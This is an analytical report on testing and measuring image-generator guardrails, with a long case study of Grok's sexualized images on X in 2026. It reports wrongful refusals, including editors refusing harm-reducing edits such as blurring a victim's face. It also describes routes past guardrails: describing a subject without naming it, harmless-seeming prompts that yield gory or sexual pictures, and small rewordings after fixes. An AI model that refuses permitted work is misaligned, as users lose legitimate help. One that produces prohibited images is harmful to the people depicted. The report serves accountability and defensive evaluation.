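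The ranges overlap, but that alone doesn't settle whether the rate fell. Comparing the two batches directly puts the change between a fall of 32 percentage points and a rise of 3. If Grok's true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The guardrails may have improved between the batches, but the results are not enough to show that they did. X and xAI did not respond when Reuters asked what they had changed.

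These ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because the requests weren't independent. One London reporter got an altered picture of a male colleague and then asked for more extreme versions in the same conversation. A chatbot that fulfills the first request in a conversation may be more likely to fulfill the rest, so ten requests in one conversation provide less information than ten in separate conversations. The two batches may also have contained different mixes of requests.

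In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Such warnings therefore often failed to stop Grok, but determining whether they had any effect would require knowing how many of the 10 unsuccessful requests contained them.

Grok's failures to comply are ambiguous too. Across both batches, 24 requests didn't produce the sexualized images, but Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it returned nothing, gave a generic error message or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Guardrails may have caused some of these outcomes and ordinary malfunctions others. If malfunctions blocked any of the requests, the guardrails' true miss rate was higher than the measured rate.

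Whether the 74 images count as failures depends on the rule applied. Reuters didn't request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the images probably fall outside the Take It Down Act. X's announced curbs applied to public posts, but they applied to some other uses only in places where such content is illegal. ChatGPT refused one of the same requests, citing a rule against editing someone's image without their consent, and under that rule all 74 images are failures.

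The comparison with the other chatbots is the strongest part of the test. Chance could explain the fall from 82 to 67 percent, but it is very unlikely to explain why one system granted most of the requests while three others granted none. The comparison also shows that companies could already block requests like these in January 2026.

### What zero failures proves

The rivals' clean record doesn't mean that their miss rate was zero. If a system's true miss rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5 percent:

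(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once n reaches a few dozen. After 10 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If Grok's rivals had each received the same 98 requests as Grok, the bound for each would be about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the zero for extremist prompts in OpenAI's September test. Images 2.0 had a miss rate of 2.56 percent in that category, which equals one failure in 39, so the category may have contained as few as 39 prompts. With 39 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7 percent. The zero is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate than Sunburst's 0.52 percent for sexual prompts, where the percentages fit a set of at least 193 prompts.

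To show that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to make about 30,000 prohibited requests without the guardrail failing once. A newsroom is unlikely to do that by hand, and the provider might well suspend its account long before the end. Developers can automate the test on their own systems, but then software also has to judge the images, and wrongly flagging even a few as prohibited would make the count unreliable.

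The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Thirty thousand trials without a failure on plainly worded English prompts would provide little assurance that the guardrails work when users write in another language, upload a photo or build up to a request over several turns.

### Sampling public output

Researchers can also study what a system has already produced, without sending it requests. They classify a random sample of its public images and scale up the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used this method to estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

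This method measures prevalence under real conditions, so it includes requests that no tester would have thought of. However, it can't provide a miss rate, because refused requests leave no public image. If prevalence falls, the guardrails may have improved, or users may have lost interest or moved to private chats.

Sampling works best when prohibited images are common. If 1 in 10,000 images is prohibited, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Most chatbots also show their images only to the person who requested them, so only the provider can draw a representative sample of them.

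### Why CSAM is so hard to test

Testing a generator for CSAM can be a crime, because a failed guardrail leaves the tester with an illegal image. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that UK developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety. As a result, developers can't find out when their safeguards fail or confirm that a fix works, according to a memorandum on the Crime and Policing Bill published by UK Parliament.

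The law also restricts who can check the classifiers that detect CSAM. Tech Policy Press argues that the few companies selling these tools face many hurdles to publishing rigorous analyses, and have little incentive to do so, when the underlying data is illegal to possess. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by partnering with NCMEC, which receives US reports of CSAM. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the partnership let the company train and evaluate its classifier on access-controlled material from past cases.

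The classifier's model card, from OpenAI (2026), separates offline from online evaluation. In an offline test, people have already labelled the images, so the developer can count the ones the classifier misses. In live use, reviewers mostly see the images it flags, so they can check whether those flags are right but can't easily count the misses. Evidence also comes from early partners such as SafetyKit, which found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, according to Newsroom America.

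Results may not carry over from one collection of images to another. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers developed with other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. A classifier's score also doesn't measure how often the generator would produce CSAM.

To study the generator itself, researchers can use a harmless stand-in, such as the child wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used. A stand-in can provide useful evidence that a training-data filter wouldn't prevent CSAM, but researchers can't use it to measure the actual rate.

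Stand-ins are of little use for testing refusals or output checks. A working guardrail should allow a picture of a child in glasses, so that test doesn't show whether it would block an abusive one. Testing with adult nudity comes closer, but it doesn't show whether the system recognizes that a person in a picture is a child. For a complete hosted product, there is no good substitute for having legally protected testers attempt to generate the prohibited material.

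### Authorised testing in the UK and the US

The UK has created a way to provide that protection. In November 2025 Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, set out amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill in a letter to another peer. They covered testing AI models for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). Ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

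The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers could examine a model before its release, though some campaigners said more needed to be done. Later that month, Lord Hanson introduced the amendments in the House of Lords and described them as a defence for authorised people to test and investigate the technology (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

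The bill has since become law. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in May, describes the defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organizations to possess "CSA image generators", meaning models optimized to create CSAM. The purpose must be appropriate, such as finding out what the models can do to help prevent crime. Possessing, adapting or supplying one of these models without such permission is a new offence under the Act, punishable by up to five years in prison.

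The testing defence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on ministers making regulations specifying who may test and on what terms, so passing the Act did not by itself authorize testing. In August 2026, the Act's official text still marked the section that creates the image-generator offence in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a company that does not want to know how its model performs could decline to take part.

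US federal law has traditionally offered much less. It provides a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images of child pornography and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. That might help someone who found such an image by accident, but it is of little use to a team that must run thousands of prompts and keep the results for analysis. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed to encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, which is a different task from testing a finished model.

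## How guardrails fail in deployed products

A guardrail fails when it allows an image that the rules prohibit or refuses one that they permit, and fixing it requires a better check. If the rules permit an offensive image, the guardrail hasn't failed, and preventing such images requires a new rule. In the Guardian's hijab test, ChatGPT and Grok may well have been following their makers' policies. Gemini's response looks more like a guardrail failure, since it made an edit that it had first refused.

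Published tests point to at least six kinds of failure. They overlap, and a single incident can involve several.

| Kind of failure | Layer that should catch it | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|
| The check reads the instruction but largely ignores the uploaded picture | Input check | Better training data for categories other than nudity |
| The picture looks harmless but helps someone do harm | Output check | A more specific definition of harm |
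| The outcome depends on how the user words the request | Output check | Data on what the prohibited subjects look like |
| Some groups get less protection | Input and output checks | More representative data |
| A harmless-seeming request produces violent or sexual pictures | Output check | A product decision to block such content when nobody asked for it |
| The system blocks a permitted request | Whichever check blocked it | A definition that considers what the edit is for |

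Product design can add to these problems. For example, Grok's users sexualized a photo step by step and found that its public and private versions had different limits.

### Reading the instruction but not the picture

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image editors consider the uploaded picture as well as the instruction. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, which appeared that November, contains 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, in 11 categories that include hate, violence, sexual content and politics.

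The researchers paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three were meant to make the picture less harmful, such as by blurring sensitive details, and three were meant to make it more harmful. Because the instructions were the same for every picture, a consistent difference in how the system responded to safe and unsafe pictures would show that it was responding to the picture.

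This produced 5,940 pairs, which the researchers sent to four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and Alibaba's Qwen editor in both its hosted and downloadable versions. The table shows the share of requests that the Google and OpenAI systems refused.

| Instruction | Gemini: safe picture | Gemini: unsafe picture | GPT: safe picture | GPT: unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
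| Neutral | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Make it less harmful | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Make it more harmful | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The instruction affected refusals far more than the picture did. Neither system refused noticeably more harmful instructions when the picture was also violent or hateful. The similar rates in the bottom row aren't a fault in themselves, because a system should refuse a harmful instruction whatever the picture shows. But a check that used both the instruction and the picture should catch more harmful instructions when the picture is also violent or hateful.

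Sexual pictures were an exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2 percent of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category and 24.4 percent of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 60.4 and 14.8 percent. With hateful pictures, GPT allowed slightly more edits to the unsafe ones (68.1 percent) than to the safe ones (65.9 percent). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the categories to the maturity of nudity detection, which companies have used for more than a decade.

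Better training data would therefore probably help the input check recognize other kinds of unsafe picture, but it wouldn't settle whether a system should brighten a violent photograph. The researchers count a refusal as the safer response but acknowledge that this is debatable, since the edit adds no violence and the picture already exists. A news photographer would have a good reason to make such an edit. The provider has to decide whether to allow it. Gemini allowed 75.8 percent of neutral edits to unsafe pictures, and not all of these are misses.

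A company's written policy may also be a poor guide to what its software blocks. The researchers read OpenAI's policy as explicitly covering political content and Google's as not addressing it. Yet GPT allowed 70.4 percent of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8 percent.

The benchmark recorded whether each system allowed an edit but did not judge the finished picture, so an allowed request may still have produced something harmless. It also used older models and did not include ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI says that this model analyses the photo and the instruction together, which is the right fix in principle.

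### Harmless to look at, harmful to use

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for harm that comes from what a picture enables rather than only what it depicts. For example, a forged bank record and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children dangerous advice about medicines can both cause harm, though neither contains nudity or blood.

Their October 2026 benchmark has 669 requests. AI agents drafted them, and each needed the approval of at least four of five human reviewers. The requested pictures serve five purposes:

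- helping someone carry out a harmful act;
- fabricating evidence or credentials;
- imitating a digital interface in order to deceive;
- borrowing the authority of an institution or profession;
- packaging harmful content so that it persuades.

Eleven image generators refused an average of 2.45 percent of a benchmark's harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 percent, but its pictures were also the most harmful. AI judges rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it achieved the request's harmful purpose, and GPT Image 2 averaged 4.93. Human ratings of 300 of the pictures agreed closely with the AI scores. More capable generators tended to make pictures that were more harmful, which makes sense because a forged document is more useful when its text is legible and its layout convincing.

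The benchmark applies its own definition of harm rather than each provider's policy, so when it reports a 2.45 percent refusal rate, some of the prompts that weren't refused may have been allowed under the provider's policy. Still, OpenAI's September test, which applied the company's own rules, also found its safeguards weakest on wrongdoing.

The output check is the natural place to catch these pictures because it can read the finished document. Zhu and colleagues tested current detectors on 500 generated pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones in the same formats.

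| Detector | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and request | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with a specific policy | 80.4% | 0% |
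| GPT-5.4 with a specific policy | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2, Google's classifier for other developers, flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart here. Google didn't build it to detect forged documents, though.

Under the specific policy, the model checks three conditions for each of the five purposes: whether the picture contains relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the picture's design supports that harm. It also looks for context that makes the picture harmless. It flags the picture only if all three conditions hold for at least one purpose and no such context applies.

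GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 62.6 percent with the general policy to 90.8 percent with the specific one, without new training. Qwen3-VL, a small open-weight model, also did better with the specific policy than GPT-5.4 did with the general one. This is good evidence that the vague definition limited detection more than a lack of data did.

The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the researchers built the benchmark and the policy around the same five purposes. Zero false alarms in 200 pictures is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The method also needs an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one.

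Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful pictures when it received the request along with the picture. An output check that examines only the picture therefore lacks useful evidence, at least for this kind of harm.

### When the wording decides

Some guardrails seem to respond to particular words more than to what the user wants. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the same score to two harmful instructions from EditSafetyBench, but OpenAI's image editor refused one every time and allowed the other a third of the time.

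*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 report from Sony AI, measured the effect of wording on a larger scale. In March 2026, the researchers sent 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and commercial logos to 14 models. A third of the prompts named the subject, and the others only described its appearance. A user might write such a description to avoid a guardrail, or without having that subject in mind. Sony has an interest in the question because it owns many films and games.

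The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80 percent of the prompts that named the subject. They refused nearly all of those about celebrities and characters, and most of the ones they allowed were about logos. On average, all 14 models refused 7 to 8 percent of the prompts that described the subject without naming it, and 27 to 28 percent of these prompts produced a recognizable celebrity, character or logo.

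The contrast between 80 percent and 7 to 8 percent exaggerates the effect of wording, because the lower figure also covers more lenient models, including three open-weight ones that never refused anything. Amazon's Titan Image G2 offers a fairer comparison. It refused about half of all prompts, and about 80 percent of those with names. Its approximate refusal rate for descriptions must therefore have been:

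(50 − 80 × 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 35 percent

A fall from 80 to 35 percent is still large, and it means a user could often get past the guardrail without technical skill.

The refusal rates are fairly reliable, because the companies' systems return an error code when they block a request. The figures for recognizable subjects are much less reliable, because the automated grader was right about only 67.7 percent of a labelled set of images, and its mistakes included many false alarms. Hoag and colleagues also stress that an image of a recognizable character doesn't necessarily breach copyright. Providers may allow some of these images, so a lower refusal rate isn't always a failure.

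A prompt check can look for a character's name, but only an image check can recognize the character however the user asked for it. An image check needs reference data for each protected subject, which is practical for Superman but much harder for every minor video game character. Famous subjects also need the check more, because they appeared in the pictures 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, while the models refused prompts about them only 1.2 times as often.

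The strictest models refused at most 2 percent of logo prompts while blocking almost every prompt that named a superhero. This looks like a product decision, perhaps made because people often have legitimate reasons to draw a logo. Data probably doesn't explain the difference, since a company that can recognize "Wonder Woman" in a prompt can surely recognize "Apple". OpenAI's DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused logos more than any other category.

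### Uneven protection

*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) examined whether AI models repeat people's well-documented tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexual than white girls of the same age. The study measured how often four image generators refused sexualized requests about girls and young women of different races. Only Meta's generator refused any of them.

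Meta's generator refused such requests less often when they concerned Black girls than when they concerned white or Asian girls, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers could send only a limited number of requests without risking a block, and some groups had as few as 15 for a given prompt. With 15 requests per group, even 10 refusals for one group and 5 for another would not be a significant difference (p = 0.14, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The result justifies a larger test but doesn't establish that the refusals were biased.

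The evidence of bias in the pictures themselves is stronger. The researchers requested images of girls and young women of stated ages and had 192 people in the US rate the results. In images from Meta's generator, raters judged Black subjects to be up to 2.2 years older than white subjects of the same stated age, and their clothes to be up to 0.27 points more revealing on a five-point scale. With Playground v2.5, an open model, the differences reached 3.5 years and 0.77 points.

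Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 showed no consistent racial difference in these ratings. But they refused no requests, and for the teenage ages tested, they produced more revealing clothing than the other two models did, whatever the subject's race. Similar results across races therefore don't show that a model's guardrails are protecting any group.

If a generator draws a Black girl as older than the user specified, an output check that estimates age from the picture may classify her as an adult. Castleman and Korolova did not test this, but the racial gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier is direct evidence of unequal detection.

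Refusals also depended on how the request conveyed age. When the researchers conveyed a similar age differently, Meta's refusals fell by 91 percent for Black girls and 74 percent for white girls. The input check should treat equivalent descriptions of age alike, and the output check should catch what the input check misses.

More representative training data would probably help both the generator and the checks. Larger tests that report results by group would probably help too, because an overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority group. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card mentions several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, and results by group could be a useful addition to those.

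A provider can also remove the disparity by refusing almost everything. Google's Imagen models refused so many requests for pictures of minors that the study couldn't include these models. Such broad refusal protects children of every race, but it also blocks harmless requests, such as a teacher asking for a drawing of a classroom.

### Pictures nobody asked for

Mindgard got gory and sexualized pictures from ChatGPT with a request that seemed harmless and didn't specify what the pictures should show. It told OpenAI in May 2026 but received only an automated reply, according to a June BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they found the block easy to get around.

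After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said further small changes to the request still produced concerning pictures. The researchers also told the BBC that an earlier fix, meant to stop nude deepfakes of real people, had also failed, and showed a new image as evidence.

Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from the publicity. But the BBC saw some of the pictures, and OpenAI did not dismiss the problem. The report gives no success rate, so it's unclear how often the request worked or whether ordinary users got such pictures by accident.

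In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the same technique worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be accurate, because if one attempt in 20 succeeded, ten independent attempts would still all fail 60 percent of the time. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, did not respond to Axios.

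The input check has little basis for blocking a request when its wording contains nothing objectionable. Blocking one version of the request leaves every other version available, which may be why OpenAI's fixes didn't last.

The output check should have caught the pictures, and the reason it didn't isn't public. OpenAI's rules on model behaviour forbid erotica and extreme gore but make exceptions for contexts such as news, history and art, so the company may tolerate some violent pictures to avoid blocking legitimate ones.

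If so, the provider could help by limiting violence and nudity more strictly when a user gives no reason for either. This would inconvenience few users, because people who want a battlefield for a history lesson usually say so. It wouldn't stop someone who invents a reason, but it would cover cases like this one without relying on a list of forbidden requests.

Newer models may not resist deliberate testing much better than older ones, judging by *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarizes an October Ars Technica report on recent models from both companies.

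### Refusing the wrong requests

EditSafetyBench also measured wrongful refusals. On safe pictures with risky themes, Gemini refused 10.9 percent of neutral and harm-reducing edits, and GPT refused 7.0 percent. On 200 everyday photographs from another dataset, the rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini and 0.7 percent for GPT. Many of the wrongful refusals therefore affect people whose work or interests involve difficult subjects.

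Both systems did worse on requests to make unsafe pictures less harmful, each refusing about a fifth of them. A journalist might make such a request to blur a victim's face before publication, or a charity worker to prepare evidence of abuse. Both systems refused these requests almost as often as neutral edits to the same pictures. The refusals seem to have depended more on the unsafe picture than on whether the edit would hide the harm.

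This makes it harder to fix checks that ignore the picture. Making an input check more sensitive to unsafe pictures would probably block more of the people trying to blur them. Yang and colleagues suggest combining a picture check with a judgment about the purpose of the edit, so that the system allows edits that reduce harm and blocks those that increase it. This requires a better definition more than it requires more data. Only the provider can tell which layer needs the change.

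Providers have less incentive to fix wrongful refusals than failures to block prohibited images. A prohibited image can lead to a fine or bad press for the provider, while a wrongful refusal mostly affects the user, who loses time or gives up. Some users may move to a tool with fewer limits. The downloadable version of Alibaba's editor carried out every edit in the benchmark, including the harmful ones.

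## Grok's sexualized images, December 2025 to November 2026

Grok is the best-documented case of the opposite failure, in which a system grants requests it should refuse. In January 2026 the chatbot posted millions of sexualized images on X. Regulators in several countries opened cases, and two US states are now suing over whether its developer, xAI, deliberately left the guardrails weak. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

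### The surge and the January limits

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. A user can tag Grok's account in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok answers in the same public thread. Once Grok could edit images, a user could ask for an altered version of a stranger's photo and have Grok publish it underneath the original. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) compares this single reply with the four steps that making and sharing a sexual deepfake used to take: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else.

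According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, the Associated Press reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Use rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any posted image with one click. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

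Grok posted over 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images.

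X then imposed two limits:

- On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day), it restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply.
- On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

Conger and colleagues found that after the second change, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. X seems to have blocked requests for bikinis, the example in its announcement, more thoroughly than requests for sexualized images in general.

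Neither limit covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. When the Reuters reporters asked the separate chatbot later that month for sexualized pictures of people who had not consented, it produced them in most cases.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter giving it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general of US states, territories and the District of Columbia also wrote to the company. Their demands included deleting the existing images, acting against users who made illegal ones and letting every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's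 *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*.

The last of these demands would give the system information about consent that no classifier can get from a picture. But it would help only with photos that people post themselves, and would not stop a former partner from uploading someone else's picture.

### Four measurements

Four groups measured how much of Grok's public output was sexualized, and their results range from 3 to 65 percent.

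The highest figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized. This implies a total of about 3 million sexualized images, or 190 a minute. The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95 percent.

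The sample was random and large enough that the sampling error on the 65 percent figure is less than one percentage point either way. The figure depends much more on how the group defined a sexualized image. It counted any photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. That would include a picture of an invented woman in swimwear on a beach, or a photo that a user edited to put herself in a swimsuit. The group did not collect the requests or the original photos, so it could not determine how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualized.

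The same sample contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. An AI-assisted process found the candidates, and people then checked that each subject was clearly under 18. That count scales up to an estimated total of about 23,000 images, with a range of 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. According to Oregon's Department of Justice, nearly 30 percent of the images of children found in the study were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later.

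These images were not necessarily CSAM, because the study's definition included swimwear. Some may well have been illegal, but the study didn't determine how many, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, therefore overstates the finding when she writes that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images.

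Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. This dispute makes a separate estimate especially useful. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model found images containing women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. At least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women, an estimate the article calls conservative.

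AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published earlier, on 5 January, covered more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 percent, close to the newspaper's 41 percent for women, although minimal attire and sexual content are different measures. The group also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the images, so the guardrails were weak for more than sexual content.

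AI Forensics reports that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is four times the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5 percent, but it covers images of young people in general, includes 18-year-olds and relies on Google's Gemini to estimate age.

The Delft study came later and was narrower. It counted only conversations in which a user explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied it.

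| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | Images from 1–7 January, scaled to 31 December–8 January | Published 5 January | 19 February–27 March |
| Sample | 20,000 images | 525,000 images | More than 20,000 images | 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image |
| What counted | Photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in revealing clothes | Sexualized image of a woman | Person in minimal attire | Explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok granted |
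| Grader | AI tool; people checked images of apparent children | Two AI models; people checked a selection | Gemini for ages | AI model, then one person |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 53% | About 3% |

All four results could be correct because the studies used different criteria. The first three are based on what the pictures looked like, and the fourth is based on what a user asked Grok to do to someone. A picture of a real man in underwear counts in the first and third columns but not in the second, and a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit doesn't count in the fourth.

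None of the four is a miss rate, because they all leave out refused requests.

### From 2,643 flagged conversations to 1,526

The Delft researchers first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets researchers request public data about the risks of large platforms. After X declined, they used ten accounts of their own to record recent Grok replies at random times of day. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

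This gave them about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these. They then used Qwen3.5, an open-weight vision-language model from Alibaba, to classify whether the user had requested NCII and whether Grok had complied. Both were classified as true for 2,643 conversations, or 5.3 percent of those with retrievable images.

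One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, so the model's flags were right only 58 percent of the time. A fully automated study would have reported a rate almost three-quarters too high. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the images.

Consent was harder to establish, because a user can lie about being the person in the picture, and someone who writes "her" may have that woman's permission. Users presented themselves as the person shown in 57 of the confirmed conversations and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. The confirmed conversations make up 3.05 percent of the image conversations, or 2.94 percent without those 57.

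The true share is probably higher. Fontana and colleagues estimate that the model missed very few cases, based on 200 conversations that three people labelled. But the model had flagged half of those 200, while in the full data unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones 18 to 1. The reported recall of about 98 percent is consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the sample. If 1 percent of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, the additional 470 or so would raise the share to 4 percent. One case is too few for a firm correction, since the same result is compatible with anything from about 80 to 2,600 missed cases in the full data.

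The 1,436 image conversations that the team couldn't analyse may also have contained more abuse than the rest, because users or X might have deleted those pictures because they were abusive. If all of them had been NCII, the share would have been 5.8 percent. But the three people who labelled the 200 conversations sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person, so a stricter reviewer might have confirmed fewer cases.

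Most of the confirmed requests were for edits to clothing. About 60 percent were for a more revealing picture, 54 percent for a sexualized outfit and 42 percent for the removal of clothes or more nudity. Fewer were for a different pose (20 percent) or enlarged body parts (10 percent). These categories overlap, and three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two. An AI model assigned the categories from written summaries, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

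Only 5 percent of the requests were for swimwear, the type of clothing X named in its announcement. This would fit with X having blocked bikinis and users having moved to other outfits. But users may have preferred other outfits all along, and the study has no data from before the limits to rule that out.

A single person was the target in 86 percent of the conversations, and 81 percent of all targets appeared to be women. By public role, 25 percent of targets were content creators, 24 percent celebrities, 23 percent private individuals and 5 percent politicians, with most of the rest classed as "other." The gender figures are reliable because the model's labels matched human labels 99.5 percent of the time. Its labels for public role matched only 52 percent of the time, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. Private individuals were among the targets, but their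 true share could be well above or below 23 percent.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone who requested an image. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each in a sample that captured only part of Grok's activity. Account bans could therefore have prevented much of this abuse without better image classification. X should also have been able to identify the people responsible, because by then only paying subscribers were supposed to be able to make images through Grok's account.

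### Whether the limits worked

The drop from 65 percent in early January to 3 percent in February and March doesn't establish a 95 percent improvement, because the studies didn't apply the same definition to both periods. Researchers can't regrade the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample by the Delft rule, because the group didn't collect the requests. But they might be able to grade the images in the Delft conversations by the broader January definition and see how far below 65 percent the share falls.

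The number of sexualized images on X almost certainly dropped. Conger and colleagues found a large fall in the total number of Grok's images after the restriction to subscribers, and the attorneys general, who had no reason to favor xAI, acknowledged that the new measures appeared to have reduced the volume of sexualized images. But volume can fall without a better guardrail, because restricting a tool to subscribers reduces the number of people who can misuse it, even if the system still grants all of the subscribers' requests.

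The Delft data are better evidence of the limits' failures. All of the conversations took place in public, at least five weeks after X announced its technical measures, and on the account that those measures covered. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the period. On most days they made up a low single-digit share of the image conversations, but the share exceeded 4 percent on several days and was slightly above 6 percent on one. The January measures may have stopped many edits of real people into revealing clothes, but they did not stop all of them.

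Nobody has published a comparable measurement for later in 2026, and outsiders can't sample the private chatbot's output. In the Guardian's October test, Grok still offered to put a woman in underwear, though only in a synthetic portrait.

### A guardrail failure or a selling point?

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia's complaint alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. It concludes that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Baltimore had already sued xAI on similar grounds in March, as GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reports.

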